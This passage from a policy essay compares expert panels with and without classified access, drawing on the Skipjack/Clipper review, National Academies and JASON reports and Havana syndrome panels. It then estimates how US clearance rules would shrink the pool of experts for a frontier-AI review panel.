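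Readers could now check the commission's criticism. The committee had said that the commission, after studying individual plants, might decide it was prudent to move fuel earlier at some of them. The March letter had left out those conditions and made the committee sound much more definite than it was.

According to the Academies' announcement, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Spent nuclear fuel storage poses terrorist threat*, the committee also could not get enough information from the commission to judge several security improvements. It recommended that someone independent of both the commission and the industry assess them.

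### The electric grid, 2007–2012

The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Academies how terrorists might attack the electric grid and how to limit the damage. The committee gathered its information from public sources and deliberately described some weaknesses only vaguely. It finished its report in the autumn of 2007 and expected to publish it by the end of the year.

The contract for the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) required a security review before publication. In August 2008 the Department of Homeland Security classified the entire report. The committee believed that it contained nothing restricted, so the Academies asked for the guidance behind the decision, but the department did not provide it. The Academies formally requested a new review in August 2010 and waited another two years for clearance, according to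 the report. It was published on 14 November 2012, with several pages still available only to readers with clearances.

In the foreword, the presidents of the two academies regretted the delay and said that the report had already helped the department develop a replacement transformer for emergencies. The department could therefore use the advice during the delay, but most of the people who needed it could not, including those at the private companies that own more than 90% of the grid and in the states that regulate it.

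The case also shows that work based on public facts can be classified. The National Academies control their committees and conclusions, but a sponsor still classified the finished report. The same could happen to an AI panel that relied entirely on published papers if a government agency paid for its work.

### What the release dates can measure

| Study | Completed | Public release | Who objected or withheld it | What was cut |
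|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, pit lifetimes | 20 November 2006 | 29 November 2006 | No known objection | Full report remains classified |
| JASON, pit aging letter | 23 November 2019 | Sent to Congress 6 April 2020, cleared for the public | No known objection | Classified appendix |
| JASON, plutonium aging | 25 March 2026 | 7 August 2026 (summary) | NNSA | At first all the summary's text, then only contact details; full report withheld |
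| National Academies, spent fuel | July 2004 | 6 April 2005 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Sensitive details; some findings reworded |
| National Academies, electric grid | Autumn 2007 | 14 November 2012 | Department of Homeland Security | At first everything, then several pages |

The National Academies waited longer than JASON to publish in both cases, even though a statute protects their independence. The longer wait doesn't mean they had less control. They were trying to publish nearly complete reports, while JASON's 2026 release was a two-page summary, and a panel that asks to publish very little will usually have shorter disputes.

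Comparing the first version an agency allowed with the last is more informative than counting the days between them. An agency that eventually releases nearly everything probably withheld too much at the start, although some secrets become harmless with time. That could explain part of the grid delay, but hardly the three weeks between the two plutonium summaries.

Delays would do more harm in AI than in these cases. Plutonium ages over decades, and the grid report's main findings were still relevant after five years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so after a nine-month dispute the public might be reading about a model that few people still used.

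Agencies do not always release reports that the law requires them to publish. In 2003 the NNSA dissolved a 15-member advisory committee that had just finished a report on the agency's work. FACA requires such reports to be public, but the agency held this one back for legal review, and one of its offices recommended withholding it as "dated" and "sensitive", according to Government Executive's *Energy Department might not release disbanded committee's report* (2003).

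### Reports nobody knows to ask for

People outside government knew that all three disputed studies existed. Congress had ordered the ones on spent fuel and plutonium, and the National Academies could press for the release of their own grid report. Nuclear Watch New Mexico has also sued for an internal Energy Department review of pit production (Horwath, 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*), which it could do because it knew the review existed.

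A records request has to describe the record sought, which is difficult when a sponsor has ordered a study privately and even the title is secret. Some reports become public in other ways, but nobody can rely on that. In 2006, for example, a newsletter obtained a copy of a JASON study on the military's use of oil, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New from JASON*.

There may be many JASON reports that the public doesn't know about. If JASON completes 10 to 15 studies a year and half to three-quarters are classified, as in 2011, it produces roughly five to eleven classified reports annually. Without a list of titles and completion dates, outsiders cannot tell how many of these an agency has withheld or for how long.

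Release records also don't show whether a report was softened before it was finished, or whether a public summary fairly represents the secret text. In the 2026 plutonium summary, JASON warned that some statistical analyses were "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous outside review. The warning may have been about a particular laboratory's work, but only people with access to the full report can tell.

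## Comparisons of panels with and without classified access

People who cannot read a secret report can sometimes check it indirectly by looking at what experts without access to the secrets concluded about the same subject. Nobody seems to have run this comparison as an experiment, but three episodes come fairly close. They concern a secret cipher that outside cryptographers reviewed in 1993, a National Academies study of cryptography policy in which three members had no clearance, and Havana syndrome, an unexplained illness that US officials have reported since 2016.

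### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher, 1993

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan to give the public strong encryption that still allowed police wiretaps. Manufacturers would build a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper into telephones. The chip scrambled calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Every chip had its own key, and two organisations would each hold half of a copy of that key. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, police with a court order could collect both halves and decrypt the suspect's calls.

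Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after many people have tried publicly to break it and failed. They could not do that with Skipjack, and some suspected that the NSA had built in a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read messages without the escrowed keys. To answer them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher. The experts had to obtain clearances and agree to report publicly without revealing how Skipjack worked. Six declined, as Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*.

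Some of the five who accepted already had connections to the government or the Clipper chip. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. Stephen Kent of BBN Communications already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. David Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that used the Clipper chip, so his employer had a commercial interest in the result. The others were Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University and Walter Tuchman of the company Amperif.

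*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a review of the Skipjack cipher that took just over five weeks. In June the reviewers spent three days at a research centre, where Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's attempts to break it. They then worked separately for a month, met for another three days and finished their report on 28 July. Denning ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, which NSA staff helped to program, to check whether the scrambled output looked random and whether it revealed anything about the key.

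The reviewers admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work. They mostly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and ran some tests of their own. Their confidence therefore depended a good deal on the agency's honesty and skill.

The first of their three conclusions was that nobody was likely to break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard public cipher of the time. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so Skipjack had 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it then was for DES.

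The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the date when breaking Skipjack would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. Ten halvings cut the price by a factor of about 1,000, so an attacker willing to spend 1,000 times as much could break Skipjack 15 years sooner. The reviewers' longer estimate relied on the fact that nobody had yet shown they could break DES. The cost calculation requires only the key length, so the reviewers' clearances added nothing to it.

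The reviewers had to see the design to reach their second conclusion, that there was no significant risk of a shortcut that would find the key faster than trying every possible key. The third conclusion was that Skipjack would remain strong even if its design became public. The reviewers accepted the government's reasons for secrecy, which were to protect NSA design techniques and to stop people from building devices that used the cipher without the built-in access for police.

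### Blaze's flaw, 1994

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, took no part in the review. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA lent him a plug-in computer card containing a newer version of the chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He did not have the classified details of the cipher or the escrow system. He chose to study how the chip prevented people from using Skipjack while blocking police access.

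At the start of each encrypted session, the chip sent a packet of 128 bits. The first part, 32 bits, identified the chip, and another 80 bits contained the session key, encrypted so that only someone with the escrowed key could read it. The remaining 16 bits were a checksum, a short number calculated from other information so that the receiver can detect tampering. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a packet that passed this check.

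The receiving chip did not have the sender's escrowed key, so it could test only the packet's checksum, not whether the packet really contained the session key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one in that many random packets passes by chance. A user could keep feeding random packets to a chip, without limit, until it accepted one, then send that packet instead of the real one. The person at the other end would notice nothing, and police listening in would recover a useless key.

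In its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST pointed out that the flaw did not help anyone read another person's messages, which Blaze had also said. It quoted his estimate that the search took 28 minutes and argued that this was too long for somebody waiting to make a phone call. That is fair for telephones, but the card he tested was meant for email and other data, where a half-hour delay might not matter. NIST added that government researchers had already known that users could defeat the police feature, and had accepted the risk. If so, a cleared reviewer could have learned this by asking, but most of the public learned it from Blaze.

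The five reviewers had vouched for the cipher, and Blaze defeated the wiretap system around it, so his discovery did not prove them wrong. The president had asked for outside experts to assess the algorithm, which was too narrow a question for anyone deciding whether to adopt Clipper. The reviewers realised this. They had been briefed on the packet in June and planned to cover the whole system in a later report, but they published their favourable finding on the cipher first because parts of the escrow system were still being designed. A hurried reader could have taken that finding to mean that Clipper as a whole worked.

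Before the report appeared, Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption system, told Gomes that the review would have limited value because the experts would see only part of Clipper. Bidzos was right about that, but he expected the problem to be hidden ways of intercepting people's messages, whereas Blaze found a way for people to escape surveillance.

Blaze had a device to experiment on, the freedom to choose his own question and permission to publish, all of which depended on the NSA's goodwill. His managers at Bell Laboratories also defended publication even though AT&T sold a Clipper telephone. His case therefore does not show that experts without clearances do better. A panel on frontier AI could have the same problem as the Skipjack reviewers if a sponsor asked only whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The panel might correctly answer yes while somebody else discovered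 that users could switch off the monitoring around the model.

### What happened when the cipher became public

The government published Skipjack's design on 24 June 1998. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) reports that outside cryptographers had their first observations ready the next day, after a few hours of work.

Skipjack scrambles each block of data 32 times, and cryptographers often test such a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, describe an attack on a 31-round version. They found a pattern of differences between two messages that can never occur partway through the cipher. If decrypting with a trial key produces this pattern, the key must be wrong, and an attacker can eliminate keys this way until few are left. The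 attack takes about 2^78 steps, compared with 2^80 to try every key, so it is only slightly faster and far from practical.

The attack did not carry over directly to the full cipher, so the 1993 verdict still held. But the safety margin was thinner than a reader of that verdict might have guessed. The same researchers found that removing three of the cipher's 320 simplest operations left a version that a personal computer could break in seconds. The five reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing a technique that outsiders developed five years later, but they could have warned that five weeks was too short to determine how large the margin was.

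Publication also exposed the attackers' mistakes. A second team reported an attack on 28 rounds, and in 2001 another cryptographer showed that it did not work. Only other people with access can correct a secret review in this way, unless the government later publishes the material. But the five reviewers gave the public a correct answer five years before anyone outside could check it, which was useful to people who had to decide in 1993 whether to use the chip.

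### Could the cryptography debate do without secrets?

The Clipper plan was part of a larger argument over who should be allowed to use and export strong encryption. Officials often suggested that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew. In November 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to study encryption policy as a whole. The committee had 16 members from law, business, diplomacy, computer science and intelligence, including a retired NSA official and some people deeply suspicious of government. Thirteen of them obtained security clearances and received classified briefings.

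The 13 cleared members concluded that people could debate cryptography policy "in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis", according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They found that the classified details were important to officials making immediate decisions in specific cases, but not to the question of what the general policy should be. For example, members had heard about intelligence activities by particular countries. An official dealing with one of those countries needs to know its name, but someone setting general policy needs to know only that some countries are friendly and others are not. The committee produced neither a classified version of its report nor a classified annex.

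The three uncleared members could not judge this, since they had not heard the briefings. They joined their 13 cleared colleagues in a consensus report that supported wider use of cryptography. The briefings are unlikely to have revealed an overwhelming case for the government's position, because some of the 13 would then probably have refused to sign. The consensus doesn't show that the two groups would have agreed if they had worked apart, because they spent 23 days in meetings together and the uncleared members may have relied on what their colleagues told them about the importance of the secrets.

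The cleared members' finding is persuasive partly because it went against the interests of the agencies that briefed them, which, as the committee pointed out, had every reason to present their strongest evidence. The committee conceded that it could not know whether an agency had held something back. It was reassured that several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters before and heard nothing that contradicted what they already knew. A sceptic might reply that these members are also the most likely to share the agencies' assumptions.

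Access was therefore useful here even though the secrets turned out to be unimportant, because no uncleared panel, however expert, could have answered the claim that "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". But the last clearance arrived about five months after the committee's first meeting, even with staff working to speed up the process.

The result may not apply to other subjects. Encryption policy depended largely on how people weighed privacy, trade and policing, and most of the relevant technology was public. The security of Skipjack depended on a design that people without clearance could not see. A debate about whether to license AI developers more closely resembles the encryption policy debate, while a judgement about whether a model could help with a secret weapons technique more closely resembles the Skipjack review.

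### Havana syndrome: four groups and several answers

In late 2016, US diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, extreme headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury. Officials elsewhere later reported similar problems. Many of those affected believe Russia attacked them with a device that emits some form of energy.

The State Department asked JASON about the Cuban cases in 2018. The Jasons wrote a secret report, and a redacted version became public in 2021. They focused on recordings some of the diplomats had made of strange noises, and concluded that the most likely source was a species of cricket. They also thought it implausible that a single energy source had produced both the noises and the symptoms, and suggested that psychological effects might explain part of the illness. JASON returned to the subject in 2021, but a second study by the same group is not an independent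 check on the first.

A National Academies committee reached a very different view in December 2020. The State Department had commissioned this study too, but the committee did not have the intelligence files. Its 19 members came mostly from medicine and related sciences, and they paid particular attention to patients whose symptoms had begun suddenly, with a sound or pressure that seemed to come from one direction. They judged directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible of the explanations they considered for those cases, but acknowledged large gaps in the data.

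The intelligence agencies then assembled a panel of experts from inside and outside government and gave them classified material. In 2022 this panel also found that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an external source could "plausibly" have caused some of the episodes, according to Katie Bo Lillis in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*.

The agencies' own analysts were more sceptical. In March 2023 they reported that they could not link any case to a foreign adversary and thought one was very unlikely to be responsible. They repeated the main conclusion in January 2025, although two agencies now saw roughly an even chance that a foreign power had at least developed a weapon that could cause such harm.

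### Access, discipline or timing?

Access to classified material explains little of the disagreement between the panels. JASON and the 2022 panel both had it, but they leaned toward opposite conclusions. The 2022 panel reached conclusions close to those of the National Academies committee, which did not have access to the intelligence. The agencies' analysts had more access than any of the panels but still disagreed among themselves in 2025.

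Differences in discipline seem more important, mainly because they affected where each group began. The Jasons started with recordings and asked what could have made the noise, as a physicist might, while the National Academies committee started with patients and asked what could have made them ill. Both could be right about their own evidence, since a person can record a cricket and still have an illness with some other cause. But a group that thinks the noise is the best clue will take the cricket as a reason to doubt the whole story, while one that relies more on the symptoms will give it little weight.

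The panels and the intelligence analysts also answered different questions. The 2022 panel considered whether a form of energy could cause the symptoms, while the analysts considered whether a foreign government had caused them. The answer to the first question can be yes even if the answer to the second is probably no.

Timing probably had less effect on the panels. Reports of cases spread around the world after 2018, so later panels had more to examine, but the 2020 and 2022 panels still reached similar conclusions. Their agreement confirms less than it appears to, because the Stanford microbiologist David Relman led both.

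A clearance lets experts read existing records, but none of the groups could recover evidence that nobody had collected, such as results from tests that doctors should have run in 2017. Lillis notes that doctors tested some patients long after their symptoms began, and that patients did not all have the same symptoms.

Timing, and perhaps politics, matters much more in explaining why the 2023 and 2025 assessments were later withdrawn. Tulsi Gabbard withdrew both in June 2026, when she was about to leave office as director of national intelligence. Her office told the intelligence agencies that the assessments had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the 2023 assessment had misrepresented an NIH study, according to New India Abroad's *NIH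 chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*.

Some of the criticism predated the change of administration. Crawford, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee, alleged in the interim report *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* (2024) that the 2023 assessment lacked analytic integrity. After the withdrawal, he called both assessments "flawed, fraudulent, and manufactured" in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026).

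Withdrawing an assessment does not establish that the opposite is true. If the accusations are right, even readers with full clearances saw only selected evidence. If the accusations are wrong, an official withdrew careful work because its conclusion was unpopular. People without access cannot tell which happened, because both sides say that the important evidence is secret.

The government has continued to treat directed energy as a serious possibility. In July 2026 the Pentagon renamed its investigating team after directed energy, according to the commentary *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). In the last weeks of the Biden administration, officials secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts, Lillis reports. The device is evidence only about whether such an attack is possible, not whether one happened. On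 17 November 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) voted to release an unclassified report on its own investigation. Ten years after the first cases, there is still no agreed answer against which to judge the panels.

### Why these cases cannot settle the question

| Group and date | Access | Members | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack reviewers, 1993 | Secret design and NSA staff | Five cryptographers and security specialists | No significant risk that anyone would break the cipher for decades |
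| Blaze, 1994 | A working device, no classified details | One researcher | Users could defeat the wiretap feature |
| Outside cryptographers, 1998–2005 | Published design | Several teams | Attack on 31 of 32 rounds; full cipher survived |
| Cryptography policy committee, 1996 | 13 of 16 members cleared | Law, business, intelligence, computing and other fields | The policy debate did not need secrets |
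| JASON on Havana syndrome, 2018 | Cleared | Jasons | Recorded noises were probably crickets; one energy source could not plausibly explain everything |
| National Academies on Havana syndrome, 2020 | No intelligence files | 19 experts, mostly medical | Pulsed radio energy most plausible for some cases |
| Intelligence community panel, 2022 | Classified material | Experts inside and outside government | Pulsed electromagnetic energy plausible for some cases |
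| Intelligence assessments, 2023 and 2025 | Most access | Government analysts | Foreign responsibility very unlikely; withdrawn in June 2026 |

The groups in each case differed in several ways besides access, any of which could account for what they found. The Skipjack reviewers and Blaze examined different parts of the system. The cryptographers who attacked Skipjack after 1998 had years to work, a newer technique and a published design, while the reviewers had five weeks.

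The experts also chose whether to take part. Six of the 11 people NIST invited refused, and they may have been the ones most suspicious of the NSA or least willing to accept limits on what they could say. If those six would have looked harder for a trap door, the panel agreed partly because they were absent. Comparing the people who accepted with outside critics therefore doesn't separate the effect of seeing classified material from differences in who agrees to see it.

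The groups also sometimes overlapped. Relman had a role in two Havana panels, and there were other examples in cryptography. Kent chaired a panel on US policy for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and Denning was also a member. The panel's report, Landau, Kent and colleagues' *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (1994), also lists Clint Brooks, an NSA official, as an author. Agreement between panels is much weaker evidence when the same few people sit on several of them.

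### A cleaner test

A better comparison would give a cleared group and an uncleared group the same question on the same day, with the same deadline and the same public evidence. The groups would work separately and record their answers before seeing each other's. This would remove the differences in timing and wording that make the historical cases hard to compare, but the groups could still contain different kinds of people.

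Random assignment would separate the effect of classified access from the effect of the experts' backgrounds and opinions. Suppose an organiser recruits 40 experts who already hold clearances and gives the classified file to 20 of them, chosen at random, while the other 20 answer without it. Any consistent difference between the two groups' answers is then probably due to the file.

The organiser could add a third set of 20 equally qualified experts who cannot get a clearance or do not want one, and give them only the public evidence. Comparing their answers with those of the cleared experts who did not see the file would show how leaving such people out changes a panel's answers. Comparing only the first and third sets would not separate this effect from the effect of seeing the file. The two effects might even cancel out, if the file improves a panel's judgement about as much as excluding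 these experts reduces it.

It would be best to divide each set of 20 into four groups of five. A forceful chair can sway a committee, so with only one committee on each side, nobody could tell whether a difference came from classified access or from the chair.

The questions should have answers that will become known within a reasonable time, unlike the cause of Havana syndrome. In AI, an organiser might ask whether a new model will complete a particular cyberattack exercise in a government test next month. Every expert would get the same company-granted access to the model, but only one group would also see classified results from earlier tests. Each group would give a probability, and the organiser could score it by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. If the model succeeds, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and one of 0.5 scores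 0.25. The organiser would need a few dozen questions, because a single one would prove very little.

Scores cannot show whether a group noticed that the sponsor had asked the wrong question, which was the main problem with the Skipjack review, so each group could also list important questions missing from its instructions. Cleared referees who did not take part could then compare the lists and check whether the groups' answers differed because of the secret evidence or because of ordinary disagreements about the public evidence.

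The organiser would also need to publish the results carefully. If uncleared experts put the chance that a method works at 10% and cleared experts put it at 90%, a hostile government would learn from the gap that the secret file contains something worth stealing. Publishing average scores over many questions, after a delay, would reveal much less and still show whether the classified information had improved the experts' judgement.

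## Clearance rules and workforce figures: which experts are left out

Finkbeiner reported that all JASON members held Top Secret clearances in 2011, so a scientist who could not get one had little hope of joining. The same rule could exclude much of the field from a panel on frontier AI, because many leading researchers in the United States come from abroad. Other researchers would refuse to give up the freedom to publish, and some have a financial stake in the companies the panel would review.

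### Who can get a US clearance

To get a clearance, a person needs a government agency, or a contractor such as MITRE, to put them forward for work that requires classified information. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, contractors must make as few requests as the work allows and must not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A contractor therefore could not request clearances for 50 AI researchers just in case an emergency came up. An agency may have more freedom, because experts who advise it directly fall under its own procedures.

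An applicant for a clearance has to prove US citizenship and complete the SF-86, a long questionnaire on subjects such as relatives, foreign travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and some agencies add a polygraph test. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017). The directive requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so a borderline applicant is likely to be refused.

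The guideline on foreign influence probably matters most for AI researchers. Officials may count a foreign relative, colleague or friend against an applicant if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. They also consider whether the foreign country tries to get secrets from Americans. A US citizen with parents in Beijing and co-authors at a Chinese university would face harder questions than one whose relatives all live in the United States. Such ties can be acceptable if the applicant's loyalties in the United States are deep enough, and dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.

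When officials review an applicant's finances, they look mainly for unpaid debts, tax problems and unexplained wealth, but also for large investments in foreign businesses. A legally acquired fortune in an American AI company's shares raises no obvious problem under these guidelines, but it would worry most readers of a report on that company's models. A panel would therefore need a separate rule on conflicts of interest.

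Drug use can also count against an applicant, though less so if it was long ago. *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that ongoing marijuana use still disqualifies people, even though the federal government has reclassified the drug. Under a 2026 ruling by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' clearance cases, past recreational use is relevant but not decisive. Refusing to answer investigators' questions normally ends the application.

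Foreign citizens do not qualify for a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, can instead give them a "limited access authorization" in rare cases when a contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable US citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that the authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one project and ends with it.

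The authorization also excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons data and anything the US government would not release to the person's own country, so a Chinese citizen would probably see nothing useful. A Canadian computer security expert might be able to read some Secret test results, but not an intelligence report on who is trying to steal model weights.

Britain is less strict about citizenship. Applicants there also need a sponsor, but the usual requirement is to have lived in the country for about five years for the Security Check and ten for developed vetting, the level that the Technology Advisory Panel requires. Departments can add their own nationality rules, and the intelligence agencies generally want British citizens on their staff. Still, a French researcher who has worked in London for a decade would have some chance of serving on a British panel, but almost none of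 serving on an American one.

### How long it takes

A first Top Secret clearance for a contractor took an average of 243 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 to decide it. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

The government's overall averages are lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, shows an average of 148 days in the second quarter for the highest-risk category, which includes Top Secret. That was down from 205 days in the first quarter but still about twice the 75-day target. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They also include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change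 Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes. A professor who joined a panel through a contractor should expect a wait closer to 243 days.

It is hard to say whether clearance waiting times are shorter than they were a few years ago. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked were inaccurate, and that much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that unfinished investigations rose this year from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 in the third fiscal quarter.

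The supplement estimates that about 80% of people start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, although only about half of the agencies supplied data. For the highest-risk jobs, this check took 24 days on average. Starting work does not in itself give someone access to classified information, but officials can grant temporary access, normally for up to a year, if they have found nothing against the applicant.

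### The duty to submit writing for review

Most people who work for the intelligence agencies must also submit anything they write about that work, even a novel, for official review before publishing it. This duty lasts for life (Casey 2015), and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Snepp v. United States*. The agreement that people sign to see compartmented intelligence also imposes this broad duty, though not every clearance does. A panel that wanted to read about foreign attempts to steal AI models would probably need access to compartmented intelligence.

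The main complaint about prepublication review is delay. The Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* describes vague standards, no firm deadlines and reviews that often take weeks or months. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Edgar v. Coats*, one scholar who sued over the system said parts of his book were out of date by the time officials cleared it, and he worried about keeping the reviewers' goodwill. The lawsuit failed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in May 2022, as the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* records.

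A delay of a few months might be tolerable for a historian. In AI, somebody else could publish the same result first.

An article in Just Security reports that many people, including one of its authors, have declined national security posts because of lifelong review. The article argues for reform and gives no count, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The paperwork also deters people. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs rather than go through vetting.

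In May 2026 the government proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement that could extend these restrictions. Agencies could require federal workers to sign it, and it would cover "confidential" government information. Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups have objected. It is unclear how far the agreement would apply to part-time advisers.

### Where leading AI researchers come from

There are no good public figures on the citizenship of AI researchers, so most counts use the country where they were born or earned their first degree. International students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in the past decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026). At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, roughly 35% of authors at US institutions have a first degree from China, a similar share have one from the United States, and about 30% have one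 from elsewhere.

The frontier companies draw on the same people. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Eleven star recruits are a poor sample of the industry, but an organiser would want people like them on a panel.

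EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, an online reference page, gives similar figures, listing the top researchers in the United States as 37% American, 38% Chinese and 25% from other countries. Its data is older, from around 2022, but the proportions seem to have changed little since then.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States has kept most of the leading Chinese-origin researchers who were already there, but that more now seem to stay in China from the start. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of researchers with a Chinese first degree were working in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. If this continues, a citizenship rule will exclude fewer people who live in the United States and so will seem less harmful, but a US panel will be missing just as much of the world's expertise.

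None of these figures measures citizenship directly. A student who arrived from India in 2005 may well be a US citizen by now, while one who arrived in 2018 probably still has a visa or permanent residence, neither of which is enough for a clearance. The citizenship rule therefore probably excludes younger researchers more often, including many who train and test models day to day.

### What happens to 100 experts

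Suppose an organiser has a list of 100 experts who work in the United States and know enough to review a frontier model. How many could join a panel whose members must be able to read Top Secret material within six months and have no financial ties to AI companies?

For citizenship, the low case assumes that none of the people in the 60% figure for doctorates has become a citizen, which leaves 40%. The high case assumes that half of them have, which leaves 70%.

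The only real figure for experts' willingness to take part comes from the 1993 Skipjack review, when five of the 11 invited experts (45%) accepted. The sample was tiny and the subject unusually controversial, so the low case uses this figure. The high case assumes 80%.

Approval rates for outside scientists are not public, so the 80% and 95% rates are guesses. 243 days is longer than six months, and the low case assumes that only half of the experts get access in time. The high case uses the 80% of workers who start after a preliminary check and assumes that they would also get temporary access.

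The last filter is financial ties. Many of the best-known researchers work for AI companies. Some academics consult for them, own their shares or rely on them for research money and computing power. There is no reliable count of how many researchers have such ties, so the example assumes that either 30% or 60% do not.

| Filter | Low case: pass | Left of 100 | High case: pass | Left of 100 | Where the numbers come from |
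|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizenship | 40% | 40 | 70% | 70 | Doctorate share sourced; later naturalisation assumed |
| Willing to serve | 45% | 18 | 80% | 56 | Low case sourced from 1993; high case assumed |
| Approved | 80% | 14 | 95% | 53 | Assumed |
| Access within six months | 50% | 7 | 80% | 43 | Waiting times sourced; low share assumed; high share borrowed from preliminary checks |
| No financial ties to AI companies | 30% | 2 | 60% | 26 | Assumed |

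Between two and 26 of the 100 experts remain. To fill a panel of 15, the organiser would need to start with about 60 qualified people in the high case and about 700 in the low one. Finding 60 is manageable, but there may not be 700 people who could do the job.

The citizenship rule removes the most people in the table, 60 in the low case and 30 in the high case, partly because it is applied first, to the whole list. The rule on financial ties removes a larger share of the people who reach it, 70% in the low case and 40% in the high case. The order of the filters doesn't change the final number, so a fairer test is to drop one filter at a time. Without the citizenship rule, the panel could choose from five people in the low case and 36 in the high case. Without the rule on financial ties, it could choose from seven or 43. On these assumptions, the rule on financial ties shrinks the pool most,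 but it also has the weakest evidence. Among the filters based on real measurements, the citizenship rule causes the largest loss.

A panel can choose how strictly to treat financial conflicts of interest. An AI panel could copy the National Academies' exception for unavoidable conflicts for a few members with rare knowledge. It could also ask members to sell their shares, although that would not remove the conflict for those who hope to work for the company soon. The citizenship requirement is much harder to waive because it applies to the whole government.

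The low case is probably too pessimistic, because it uses the worst assumption at every step. Multiplying the filters together also treats them as independent, which they are not. People willing to spend months on government work may have fewer company ties than their colleagues, so more of them may pass the last step. But naturalised citizens are more likely to have close relatives abroad, so the high case may be too optimistic when it combines many new citizens with a 95% approval rate.

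### Losses the numbers miss

A panel can have enough members and still lack a whole field, which the example overlooks by counting everyone on the list as equally useful. An AI panel that avoided social-science studies, as JASON preferred to, would struggle to answer some of the main questions about frontier models, such as whether people do what a persuasive chatbot suggests or whether company staff report a dangerous test result to their managers. Political scientists and psychologists study these questions, and most of them have never needed a clearance.

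In its 2024 report for the National Science Foundation, JASON found that formal controls on research would discourage some people and institutions from taking part. It also endorsed its 2019 finding that the United States needs foreign scientific talent. The report covered research grants, which have lighter controls than classified work, so the effect on a cleared panel could well be stronger.

Some critics refuse clearances on principle, perhaps because they object to military work or think that nobody should judge a public danger in secret. If they stay away, the panel's report may make the field look more unanimous than it is, as may have happened with the Skipjack review. The organiser cannot fix this by inviting more people like those who accepted.

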